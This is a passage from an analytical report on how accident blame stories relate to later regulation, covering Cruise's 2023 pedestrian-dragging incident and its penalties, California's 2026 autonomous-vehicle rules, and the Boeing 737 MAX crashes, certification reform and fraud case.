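Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. It concluded that the evidence so far "does not establish" that employees tried to mislead regulators. That wording leaves deception possible, but elsewhere the firm went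 further, saying employees had tried in good faith to show the full video.

There are good reasons to trust the firm's chronology. The firm had access to internal Cruise messages that an outsider could not have read, and many of those it published are damaging to Cruise, its client. For example, it reported second-hand accounts that an employee who had met with the DMV said "we dodged a bullet" because officials had not noticed the drag. Federal prosecutors later gave Cruise credit for conducting a thorough internal investigation and publishing the findings, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

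The firm's argument against deliberate concealment is also reasonable. Cruise sent the full recording to NHTSA and showed it to city agencies on the same day as the DMV meeting, so anyone trying to hide the drag from the DMV would have had to expect the agencies not to talk to each other. But this is stronger evidence against a plan to conceal the drag than against a later decision to keep quiet, once employees realized that the DMV had missed it.

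The investigation also had serious gaps. Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, so it heard only Cruise's side of the disputed meetings. It lost some witnesses when Cruise laid off 24% of its workforce. It never interviewed two remote operators. According to a colleague's notes, one had seen the woman flung onto the car's hood, and the other had seen the car already pulling over. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm also represented General Motors (GM), Cruise's majority owner. The firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, even though GM had urged Cruise to disclose the drag in the November report to NHTSA. Exponent's technical analysis was so heavily redacted that readers could not learn how many cameras the car used.

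San Francisco's transportation agency rejected both reports as inaccurate or incomplete in its *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024). It particularly objected to Quinn Emanuel's use of the 3:30 p.m. meeting as evidence of good faith. The objection is partly fair. Cruise showed the recording, but its agenda did not mention the drag, and city officials had to raise it themselves.

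The firm's conclusion is weakest on Cruise's dealings with the press. The firm attributed Cruise's conduct to a "myopic focus" on correcting reports that blamed the company for the first collision. Smith argued that at some point Cruise began to mislead the public intentionally, and the firm's own chronology supports this. Senior leaders knew about the dragging when they chose not to correct their statement, and communications staff who also knew kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately.

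In November 2024 Cruise also admitted a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's view of Cruise's dealings with regulators. The charge concerned the written report of October 3. The paralegal who drafted it told Quinn Emanuel he did not know about the drag, but company policy required Fenrick's approval, and she had discussed the drag that morning. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement whose intent was at issue. An admission made to avoid prosecution is also weaker evidence than a verdict after a trial, because the company had other reasons to settle. Even so, Cruise formally accepted the claim of intent that Quinn Emanuel had declined to endorse ten months earlier.

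### The penalties

| Agency | Penalty | Legal ground | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV, October 2023 | Suspension of both driverless permits | Unsafe vehicles; misrepresentation or omission of safety information | Driving and reporting |
| CPUC, June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information; the case also covered misleading public comments | Reporting |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete reports under its crash-reporting order | Reporting |
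| Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | False record intended to influence a federal investigation | Reporting |

All four agencies penalized Cruise for its reporting, but only the DMV also acted on the driving. The three fines total $2,112,500. By comparison, Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

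The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) had ordered Cruise to justify itself. Among other things, the commission objected to Cruise's public claim that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise first offered $75,000, then raised its offer to the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. San Francisco asked for a fuller investigation, but SFist reports that the commission declined and relied on Quinn Emanuel's account, so the company's own report became part of the basis for its penalty.

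*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash* (2024) reports NHTSA's fine. The agency also required a plan for better crash reporting, according to CarPro's *GM's Cruise Fined $2 Million for Falsifying Crash Records*. The Justice Department's agreement requires Cruise to run a safety compliance program and report annually to prosecutors, who can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms.

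Officials did not fine Cruise for the driving, but they did treat it as a possible safety problem. On October 16, 2023, before the DMV acted, NHTSA opened a defect investigation into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, based on four incidents. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles, which repairs a defect but is not a punishment, and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a similar collision.

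Reporting failures are also easier to prove than unsafe driving. A 2021 NHTSA order already required crash reports to describe events before, during and after the crash, and anyone who compared Cruise's report with the video could see that it left out the dragging. To penalize the driving, an agency would have needed evidence about the software's design and a legal standard for how it should have behaved.

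The fines were small compared with the business losses. Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide, and Vogt and other senior executives left by the end of 2023. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business and redirect the work toward driver assistance. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension had kept Cruise from running driverless service in its main market for a year, so it probably made both problems worse, but GM might have reached the same decision without the crash.

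### California's 2026 rules

California adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, two and a half years after the crash. The California DMV describes them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer commercial service. Cars and other light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each stage, and heavy trucks, which the state had barred, must complete 500,000.

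Applicants must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe. The law firm Covington says the DMV will evaluate each case on at least 14 topics and may bring in outside experts. This process resembles the expert review the NTSB recommended to Arizona after the Tempe crash.

Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to send a manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see its driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. Companies must also report collisions, miles traveled, hard braking, certain system failures and immobilized vehicles. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather without suspending its whole permit.

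### Which provisions trace to Cruise

The evidence connects the 2026 rules more closely to years of complaints about driverless cars than to the dragging incident. Several provisions concern vehicles that get in the way. The California State Assembly records that Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections in August 2023, just after the CPUC had approved the company's round-the-clock commercial expansion. That month the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed. The 2026 rules explicitly allow the department to impose such limits. California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) justifies narrower restrictions as a response to incidents that do not call for a full suspension. The department suspended Cruise completely after the dragging incident, so that reasoning fits the August incidents better.

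Other provisions come more clearly from legislation. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, created the noncompliance notices and let emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. Under the DMV's rules, companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that police in San Bruno could not ticket a driverless car they had stopped in September 2025. The incident illustrates the problem, but it happened after the law passed and so could not have inspired it.

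Developers also influenced the reporting rules. They asked the California DMV to replace its count of disengagements, when a car leaves automated mode, with reports of safety-related system failures. The department agreed in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, because the old count included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little insight into safety. San Francisco's agencies supported the narrower restrictions and reports of immobilized vehicles in their comments (SFMTA, 2025). SFMTA later complained that the DMV had dropped a requirement for status lights that first responders could see from outside the car, after accepting industry arguments.

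Two provisions match the dragging more closely. One is the broader duty to report collisions, together with the DMV's power to demand information about specific incidents. Cruise had not filed a DMV crash report describing the accident because it understood that requirement to cover only vehicles on testing permits, and this car was operating under a commercial permit. The other is the standard for granting or revoking a permit, which now covers an unreasonable risk of "exacerbating injury" as well as causing it. That phrase fits what the Cruise car did to a woman whom another driver had already hit. These similarities suggest a link to Cruise, but they don't prove that officials wrote either provision because of it.

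### The freeway restriction on Waymo

California's next major action against a robotaxi company was much narrower. On November 11, 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

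Cruise lost its entire driverless service in California, while Waymo lost access to one type of road. The April rules may explain part of the difference, because they explicitly allow restrictions by location. Waymo's case also differed from Cruise's in ways that would have helped it under the old rules. Its cars injured nobody, and the restriction was reportedly for how they drove, with no allegation that the company had hidden anything. How they behaved around police and road closures is closer to what people complained about with Cruise in August 2023 than to the dragging incident that October.

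## The Boeing 737 MAX and the shift from pilot error to oversight

The Boeing 737 MAX is the only one of the four cases that led to a new federal law. After the Lion Air crash of October 2018, Boeing and the FAA talked mainly about what pilots should do when the aircraft's nose went down by itself. Congress passed a law changing how the FAA approves airliners twenty-six months later, after a second crash.

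### One sensor and a system pilots had not heard of

The fullest account of the aircraft's development is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. To compete with Airbus's new A320neo, Boeing chose to update a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to bring the nose down.

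Two sensors on the fuselage measured that angle, but MCAS relied on only one of them. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. Each push lasted up to 10 seconds. Pilots could reverse it with electric trim switches, but MCAS could push again five seconds after they let go. To stop it for good, they had to flip two cutout switches, which removed electrical power from the stabilizer, and then adjust the stabilizer by hand.

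Pilots already trained for a "runaway stabilizer", in which the stabilizer keeps moving without their command, and the procedure included using the cutout switches. But Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who made that decision did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. Committee staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing also did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

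A warning that the two sensors disagreed might have helped, and Boeing had promised one as a standard feature. It did not work on more than 80% of MAXs because the software enabled it only on planes with an optional display. Boeing found the problem in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020 and did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash.

Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 MAXs and could buy 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees decided to describe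 it as an addition to an existing system.

### From the first crash to the second

The day before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to the aircraft. On the next flight, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches, so the crew of Flight 610 did not know what had worked. On Flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

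On November 6, 2018, eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. It described the repeated nose-down movement and directed crews to the existing runaway-stabilizer procedure, but did not name MCAS. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to operators, with nearly the same instructions. An FAA manager had removed the only mention of MCAS from the directive's draft.

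Stephen Dickson, who later became the FAA's administrator, defended leaving MCAS out of pilots' manuals. He said that naming it could have confused pilots in an emergency, when they needed to recognize a runaway stabilizer, not troubleshoot MCAS. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the U.S. Air Force, disagreed. She told the committee that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, which slowed the diagnosis. Dickson's reasoning could justify a short checklist, but pilots can read a description of a new system on the ground.

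Boeing explained MCAS to its customers on November 10, after many of them had asked for information. Within three days, the *Seattle Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had kept pilots uninformed. The public therefore had the outline of a story about negligence, and even a hint of one about intent, four months before the second crash, but neither was enough to get the aircraft grounded.

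Later that month Boeing officials met the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots. One Boeing official called MCAS "just a little bit of software" and said the function and a trained pilot were both "part of the system". A union official answered that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". Boeing said it expected to finish a software fix in about six weeks.

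In December FAA staff forecast that if MCAS was left as it was, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, even with the directive in force. The House committee's staff describe this as a crash every two years, but the fleet was still small and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If the risk is spread evenly over the full fleet's 30 years, the forecast implies only about a 2% chance of a crash among the 300 or so MAXs flying in those seven months, which helps explain why officials were willing to wait.

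The forecast's weakness was its assumption that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. Of the two crews that had already faced the fault, one had crashed and the other had needed help from a third pilot. The FAA was in effect relying on its directive to make future crews far more successful than those two.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more before the second crash. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots need only read written material about MCAS. On February 14 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two senior House members as a "one-off". According to the committee's staff, they also focused on blaming the pilots, as Brändström and Kuipers's argument about one-off accidents would predict.

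### How strong was the case against the pilots?

There is a serious argument that the pilots could have saved both aircraft. A runaway stabilizer has an established emergency procedure, and an earlier Lion Air crew had used it to stop the same fault. By March 2019, Boeing and the FAA had also told every MAX operator the symptoms and which switches to use. Lion Air had a poor safety record, with 10 earlier accidents and a European Union ban from 2007 to 2016.

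The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches. But they had left the engines at high power, and the plane was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand. When they restored electrical power to the stabilizer, MCAS pushed the nose down again. After Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS had started the emergency but objected that the report said too little about the crew's performance.

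Bahrami told committee staff, more generally, that cockpit designers treat pilots as part of the system and rely on them to do certain things. This is true of every airliner, and few could win approval if manufacturers had to assume that pilots would do nothing after a failure.

Boeing's own test data are the strongest evidence against blaming the pilots. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew of it. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or Boeing's customers, and Boeing said it had no duty to share those documents.

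That test undermines the four-second assumption, because a professional test pilot took too long. But it was a single test, of a version of MCAS that Boeing later made more powerful, so it can't be used to estimate how often airline crews would fail. In 2019 the NTSB also found that Boeing had not accounted for the many warnings that a faulty sensor would set off together, including a shaking control column. A 2016 dissertation from the University of North Dakota had concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event.

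Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, testified from experience that being startled "interferes with one's ability to quickly analyze the crisis". Dan Carey, then president of the Allied Pilots Association, rejected the claim that American-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes. Carey's union has an interest in defending pilots, and neither man could know what happened in the two cockpits. But the Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, and the first officer had more than 4,200. The argument that the pilots were inexperienced fits the Ethiopian first officer better, since he had only 207 hours on the type.

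Pilot performance probably mattered in both crashes, but reminding pilots of the procedure was not an adequate remedy. The FAA evidently agreed, since Dickson told the committee that the agency had already decided to change MCAS as the permanent solution by the time it issued its directive in November 2018. Officials were publicly emphasizing the pilots' response while privately planning to fix the system. Without that fix, pilots risked becoming a moral crumple zone, blamed for the failures of a system most of them had only just heard of.

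### What changed after the second crash

MCAS activated four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight before it crashed on March 10, 2019. After this second crash, officials could no longer call the first a one-off. On March 11, the FAA was still waiting for proof of a common cause and told other countries that it had no data on which to act. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft anyway because the two crashes resembled each other, and the FAA followed on March 13.

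The House committee began its inquiry that month. Over 18 months it held five hearings, conducted about two dozen official interviews and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Many of the records were Boeing's own, including the minutes about downplaying MCAS and the simulator result. These documents made it harder to blame the crashes on poor training, because they showed that Boeing employees had discussed some of the same hazards before the crashes. In June 2016, for example, an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety problem. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot could fight it and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

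Victims' families described their losses to Congress. Paul Njoroge, who had lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law on the Ethiopian flight, testified that he had nightmares about his children's last moments. His testimony gave legislators a reason to keep asking questions after the FAA had grounded the aircraft, though it could not establish the cause of the crash.

Whistleblowers widened the inquiry beyond MCAS. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, had written to the program's general manager in June 2018 that schedule pressure was endangering quality. Pierson suggested shutting down the production line. He recalled the manager answering that the military, where such pauses were possible, "is not a profit-making organization". After the Lion Air crash, he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to its whole board. The board did not reply,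 and less than three weeks later the second MAX crashed.

Pierson acknowledged that he knew of no production defect that contributed to either crash, and the committee found none. His evidence therefore supports claims about Boeing's priorities much better than it explains the crashes. At a hearing in December 2019, a Democrat and a Republican pressed the FAA to interview him and inspect the factory, and it then did both.

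### Delegated certification and the compliant aircraft

The committee's most important structural finding concerned delegated certification. The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets a manufacturer's employees do some of the checks on its behalf, a practice Congress had encouraged for years. At Boeing, these employees, called authorized representatives, had to protect the FAA's interests while working for the company whose designs they were approving.

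In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave the committee, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, instead cited the survey's finding that 97% of employees understood how to report undue pressure, though that does not mean they were free from it. The committee also documented four instances in the MAX program in which representatives failed to act on the FAA's behalf. In one, a representative who knew that the sensor warning was not working agreed to postpone the fix and did not tell the FAA. Not all of these failures broke the FAA's rules.

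The FAA had weaknesses unrelated to Boeing's employees. Its offices communicated poorly with each other about MCAS, and its managers sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor. Bahrami left the agency in 2013 for a trade association that represents Boeing and returned in 2017. He played no part in certifying the MAX, so his career shows how close the FAA and Boeing were but does not explain the approval.

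Boeing and the FAA defended themselves by arguing that they had followed the rules. In December 2018 Boeing reviewed its work on MCAS and listed several analyses it had not done or updated, but found no violation. In a draft review in February 2019, the FAA also found no noncompliance. The House committee used this defense to argue that the regulations had to change if an aircraft model could meet them and still crash twice in five months.

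This reasoning moved the argument from Boeing's conduct to the oversight system, and legislators could accept it without deciding whether anyone at Boeing had lied. But it goes a little too far, because two crashes do not prove that a whole approval system is broken, and an agency may find a company compliant because the company has withheld information. Either way, the FAA needed better access to what Boeing's engineers knew.

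The committee's staff worked for the majority party and wrote with open anger at both Boeing and the FAA, but others also found problems. Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee published their own report that December. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, describes multiple inquiries that raised concerns about certification, including an international review, NTSB recommendations, and audits by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

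### The Act of December 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 as part of a large spending law. According to Elias, the two crashes instigated its changes. The deaths of 346 people might have moved Congress whatever the prevailing story, but the contents of the Act closely follow the failures that investigators had found:

| Failure in the 737 MAX case | Main response in the Act |
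|---|---|
| Boeing played down MCAS and did not tell key FAA officials about its redesign | Rules on giving the FAA safety-critical information |
| Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the redesign | Changes to system safety assessments |
| Boeing expected pilots to diagnose the fault within seconds | New guidance on human factors and cockpit design; work with other countries on pilot training |
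| Authorized representatives reported undue pressure | A ban on interfering with them or giving them conflicting work |
| Representatives did not pass concerns to the FAA | More FAA control over their selection and oversight, with FAA safety advisors |
| Managers did not act on warnings about the factory | FAA-approved safety management systems; whistleblower protections |
| Boeing delivered aircraft whose sensor warning did not work | Provisions on aircraft that do not match their approved design |
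| The FAA let Boeing omit a modern crew-alerting system, partly because of cost | Requirements for flight crew alerting |
| Boeing kept updating a design from the 1960s | A review of the rules for changed products |
| The FAA forecast more crashes and let the MAX fly | A review of the agency's risk-assessment method |

The Act also repealed two provisions of a 2018 law that had required the FAA to speed up certification and make full use of delegation, one of the most direct legislative reversals in the four cases. President Trump had signed that law on October 5, 2018, a little over three weeks before the Lion Air crash.

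Congress kept delegation, which lets Boeing's employees do some of the approval work for the FAA, but tried to make those employees more independent. Hiring enough FAA engineers to replace them would have cost much more. The Act therefore depends on the FAA to supervise employees whom Boeing still pays and promotes.

### Carrying out the Act, and the door plug

The repeal took effect at once, but most of the other provisions required the FAA to write rules, change its procedures or commission reviews. The National Academies reviewed the risk-assessment method in 2022. In April 2024, more than three years after the Act, the FAA completed its rule requiring manufacturers to have safety management systems, and it gave existing manufacturers further time to comply. It finished a rule on system safety assessments that August.

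Congress itself weakened the provision of the Act that barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not yet obtained approval for the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, and it argued that giving them a different cockpit from the rest of the family could confuse pilots. Days before the deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features across the MAX fleet. Boeing's argument had some merit, but the exemption also spared it an expensive redesign, much as the FAA's original exception had.

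Changes in behavior are harder to establish. In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress created under the Act found a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other employees on safety culture. It also found that employees still doubted they could report problems without retaliation. In later testimony to the House committee, the FAA said it was rigorously overseeing Boeing's manufacturing, including its safety management system. It welcomed Congress's decision to extend several of the Act's provisions and add annual training for authorized representatives. This testimony is the agency's account of its own activities and does not show whether Boeing's employees now feel freer to object.

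On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's Renton factory had removed the plug to allow a repair, and that nobody had replaced the four bolts that held it in place. It attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that the FAA's surveillance of Boeing had been ineffective.

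The aircraft's approved design included the bolts, so better certification could not have prevented the accident. Pierson had warned about this kind of factory failure at the same plant in 2018, but most of the Act dealt with the approval of designs. The main exception, the requirement for safety management systems, was not yet binding when the panel came off. The blowout is therefore good evidence that the Act's certification reforms covered only part of the problem, but not that they failed. The FAA responded by capping MAX production and putting more inspectors in the factory, neither of which required a new law.

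Shareholders also sued Boeing's current and former directors and officers over the safety problems that preceded the blowout. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that a Delaware court dismissed the case.

### The fraud case

While Congress was changing the oversight system, federal prosecutors were using some of the same facts to blame intentional deception. In January 2021, less than two weeks after the Act became law, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. According to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a Fifth Circuit appeals ruling in the case, the charge was that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for their acts, and prosecutors agreed to defer the prosecution.

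The settlement was worth about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. It stated that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. Four months earlier, the House committee had reached a much broader conclusion, describing a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. Prosecutors treated the FAA as the victim of a deception, whereas the committee held it partly responsible for the crashes.

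One of the two employees was Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, who had sent the request to remove MCAS from the flight manual. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, and a federal jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that the government was making him a scapegoat.

A jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, so the acquittal does not prove that nobody deceived the FAA. But it exposed the difficulty of explaining a large company's actions by what individuals intended. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told committee staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. If knowledge was that scattered, Boeing could have seriously misled the FAA without any one person knowing enough to intend it.

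The victims' families thought the settlement was too lenient and wanted a trial. The Justice Department had told a representative of the families in February 2020 that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, then negotiated the settlement without consulting them. It later apologized and blamed an internal miscommunication. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company* reports that a judge ruled on the standing of more than a dozen relatives and representatives of the dead in October 2022, and that Boeing appeared in court and pleaded not guilty in January 2023. In February 2023 the judge found that prosecutors had violated the families' right to confer but said he had no authority to change the settlement.

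In May 2024, four months after the door plug blew out, the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud. The department did not have to show that the blowout involved deception. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement that December.

In 2025, prosecutors changed course and signed an agreement not to prosecute Boeing, and on November 6 O'Connor granted their request to dismiss the charge. The deal required Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and internal safety and quality measures. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant. The department kept the power to bring the charge again if Boeing broke the terms.

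The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 31 families asked the appeals court in February 2026 to revive the case. The court refused on March 31. It held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement, that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately in 2025, and that victims could not appeal the dismissal itself. The court had called the families' challenge premature in 2023. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, called this combination of rulings "a cruel judicial bait-and-switch". Curley (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* that the court declined to rehear the case in May.

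In its March ruling, the Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS. The court still mentioned the pilots first, but it traced their unfamiliarity to Boeing. In 2026, few people still defended the pilot-error story that the crews had simply failed to follow a procedure they knew.

### What the fraud case and the Act each changed

Boeing paid more in the fraud case than any company paid in the other criminal and regulatory actions across the four cases. The fraud case also produced a formal admission that Boeing employees had deceived the FAA. But neither the company nor either employee was convicted, and after more than three years under the first agreement, Boeing had not satisfied prosecutors that it could prevent and detect fraud. The settlements placed no obligations on the FAA because, in the prosecutors' account, the agency had done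 nothing wrong.

The Act changed the duties of the FAA and of every American airliner manufacturer, including companies that had no part in the crashes, but it did not punish anyone for past conduct. It has also been easier to weaken than a criminal penalty because its effects depend on later rules, deadlines and exemptions, which officials decided after most public attention had faded.

Congress passed the Act before prosecutors charged Boeing, so the charge could not have caused it. Evidence that Boeing had concealed information from the FAA probably did contribute, because it gave legislators a concrete reason to require disclosure. The House committee used that evidence both to condemn Boeing's managers and to propose changes to the system that had failed to check them.

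The families also sued Boeing in civil court. Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, which left juries to decide only how much it owed. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports a $29 million verdict for the family of a United Nations engineer. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes the case as the third of its kind to go before an Illinois federal jury. Investors who accuse Boeing of concealing the MAX's safety problems have had less success. A federal appeals court reversed a decision that had let them sue as a class, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

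## Whether the stories caused the rules

In three of the four cases, an authority took some action within about three weeks of the accident, while lasting rules took two years or more. The two responses need separate explanations because an official who acts in the first weeks has little to rely on except the current blame story, while one who writes rules years later usually has an investigation to draw on.

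| Case | First story | Official finding | Strongest sanction | Binding rule | Time from accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Police: hard to avoid, because the victim came out of the shadows | NTSB: distracted operator, with Uber and Arizona contributing | Three years' probation for the operator | Arizona's 2021 law, without the expert review the NTSB wanted | 8 days to Uber's suspension; 36 months to the law |
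| Tesla Autopilot | Highway patrol: a truck driver failed to give way | NHTSA: weak controls on foreseeable misuse | $242.57 million verdict, under appeal | Federal crash-reporting order, 2021; recall, 2023 | From the 2016 crash, 61 months to the order and 91 to the recall |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Fire department: a woman pinned under a driverless car | DMV: unsafe vehicles and withheld safety information | Suspension of both driverless permits | California's 2026 rules | 22 days to the suspension; nearly 31 months to the rules |
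| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing and the FAA: pilots should follow an existing procedure | House committee staff: concealment by Boeing and weak FAA oversight | $2.5 billion fraud settlement | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, 2020 | From the first crash, 9 days to an FAA directive and 26 months to the Act |

Early measures tended to match early stories about who was to blame. The FAA's directive told MAX pilots to follow a procedure they already knew, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing while accusing the company of neglecting public safety. Later rules are harder to attribute to such stories.

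### Three tests

A story can have caused a rule only if it came first. This is a weak test, because most accidents produce several stories before any rule appears, and one of them is likely to match the rule. The evidence is better if the rule addresses the cause given in the story, especially if it covers a detail that no earlier proposal had. The most useful test is whether officials changed their response when the story changed and little else did.

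The operator-error story in Tempe came almost three years before Arizona's law, but the law set conditions for driverless vehicles, which have no operator to blame. In 2019 the NTSB drew attention to Uber's management and the state's oversight, but neither Arizona nor NHTSA adopted its recommendations. Weaker measures followed the stories more closely. The city changed the median where Herzberg had crossed, and Pennsylvania asked developers to supervise their operators better. The Tempe stories therefore meet the tests for causing a local repair and a voluntary policy, but not a binding rule.

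NHTSA's treatment of Tesla changed along with its account of driver inattention. In 2017 inattention was a reason to clear the car, but by 2023 it was part of the case for a recall, which only partly addressed it. However, NHTSA both told the new story and acted on it, and the many more crashes it had seen by then could have changed both its account and its response. The 2021 reporting order doesn't match any blame story, since companies must report a crash regardless of who caused it.

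The Cruise case comes closest to showing the effect of a changed story on its own. The facts of the collision stayed the same between October 3 and October 24, 2023, but in that time the DMV learned that the car had dragged the woman, and it then suspended the permits. But the new story was also new evidence of danger, so the DMV might have suspended them even if Cruise had told it everything on the first morning. The fines for incomplete reporting can be traced more clearly to Cruise's account, because without the omission there would have been nothing to fine. The 2026 rules are only loosely related to the dragging.

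The 737 MAX is the strongest case on all three tests. The FAA issued instructions for pilots while officials were emphasizing the pilots' role. Congress changed the rules for Boeing's disclosures and the FAA's oversight after investigators had blamed both. But a second aircraft crashed in March 2019, the same month the story changed. The negligence story had already circulated for four months without getting the aircraft grounded. It probably influenced what the Act contained more than whether Congress acted.

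### Stories prepared in advance

Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, in *Crisis exploitation*, describe the aftermath of a crisis as a framing contest in which officials and their critics try to escape blame, build political capital, and defend or advance the policies they support. On this view, people may choose a story because it suits a policy they already wanted, in which case the story would precede the rule without causing it.

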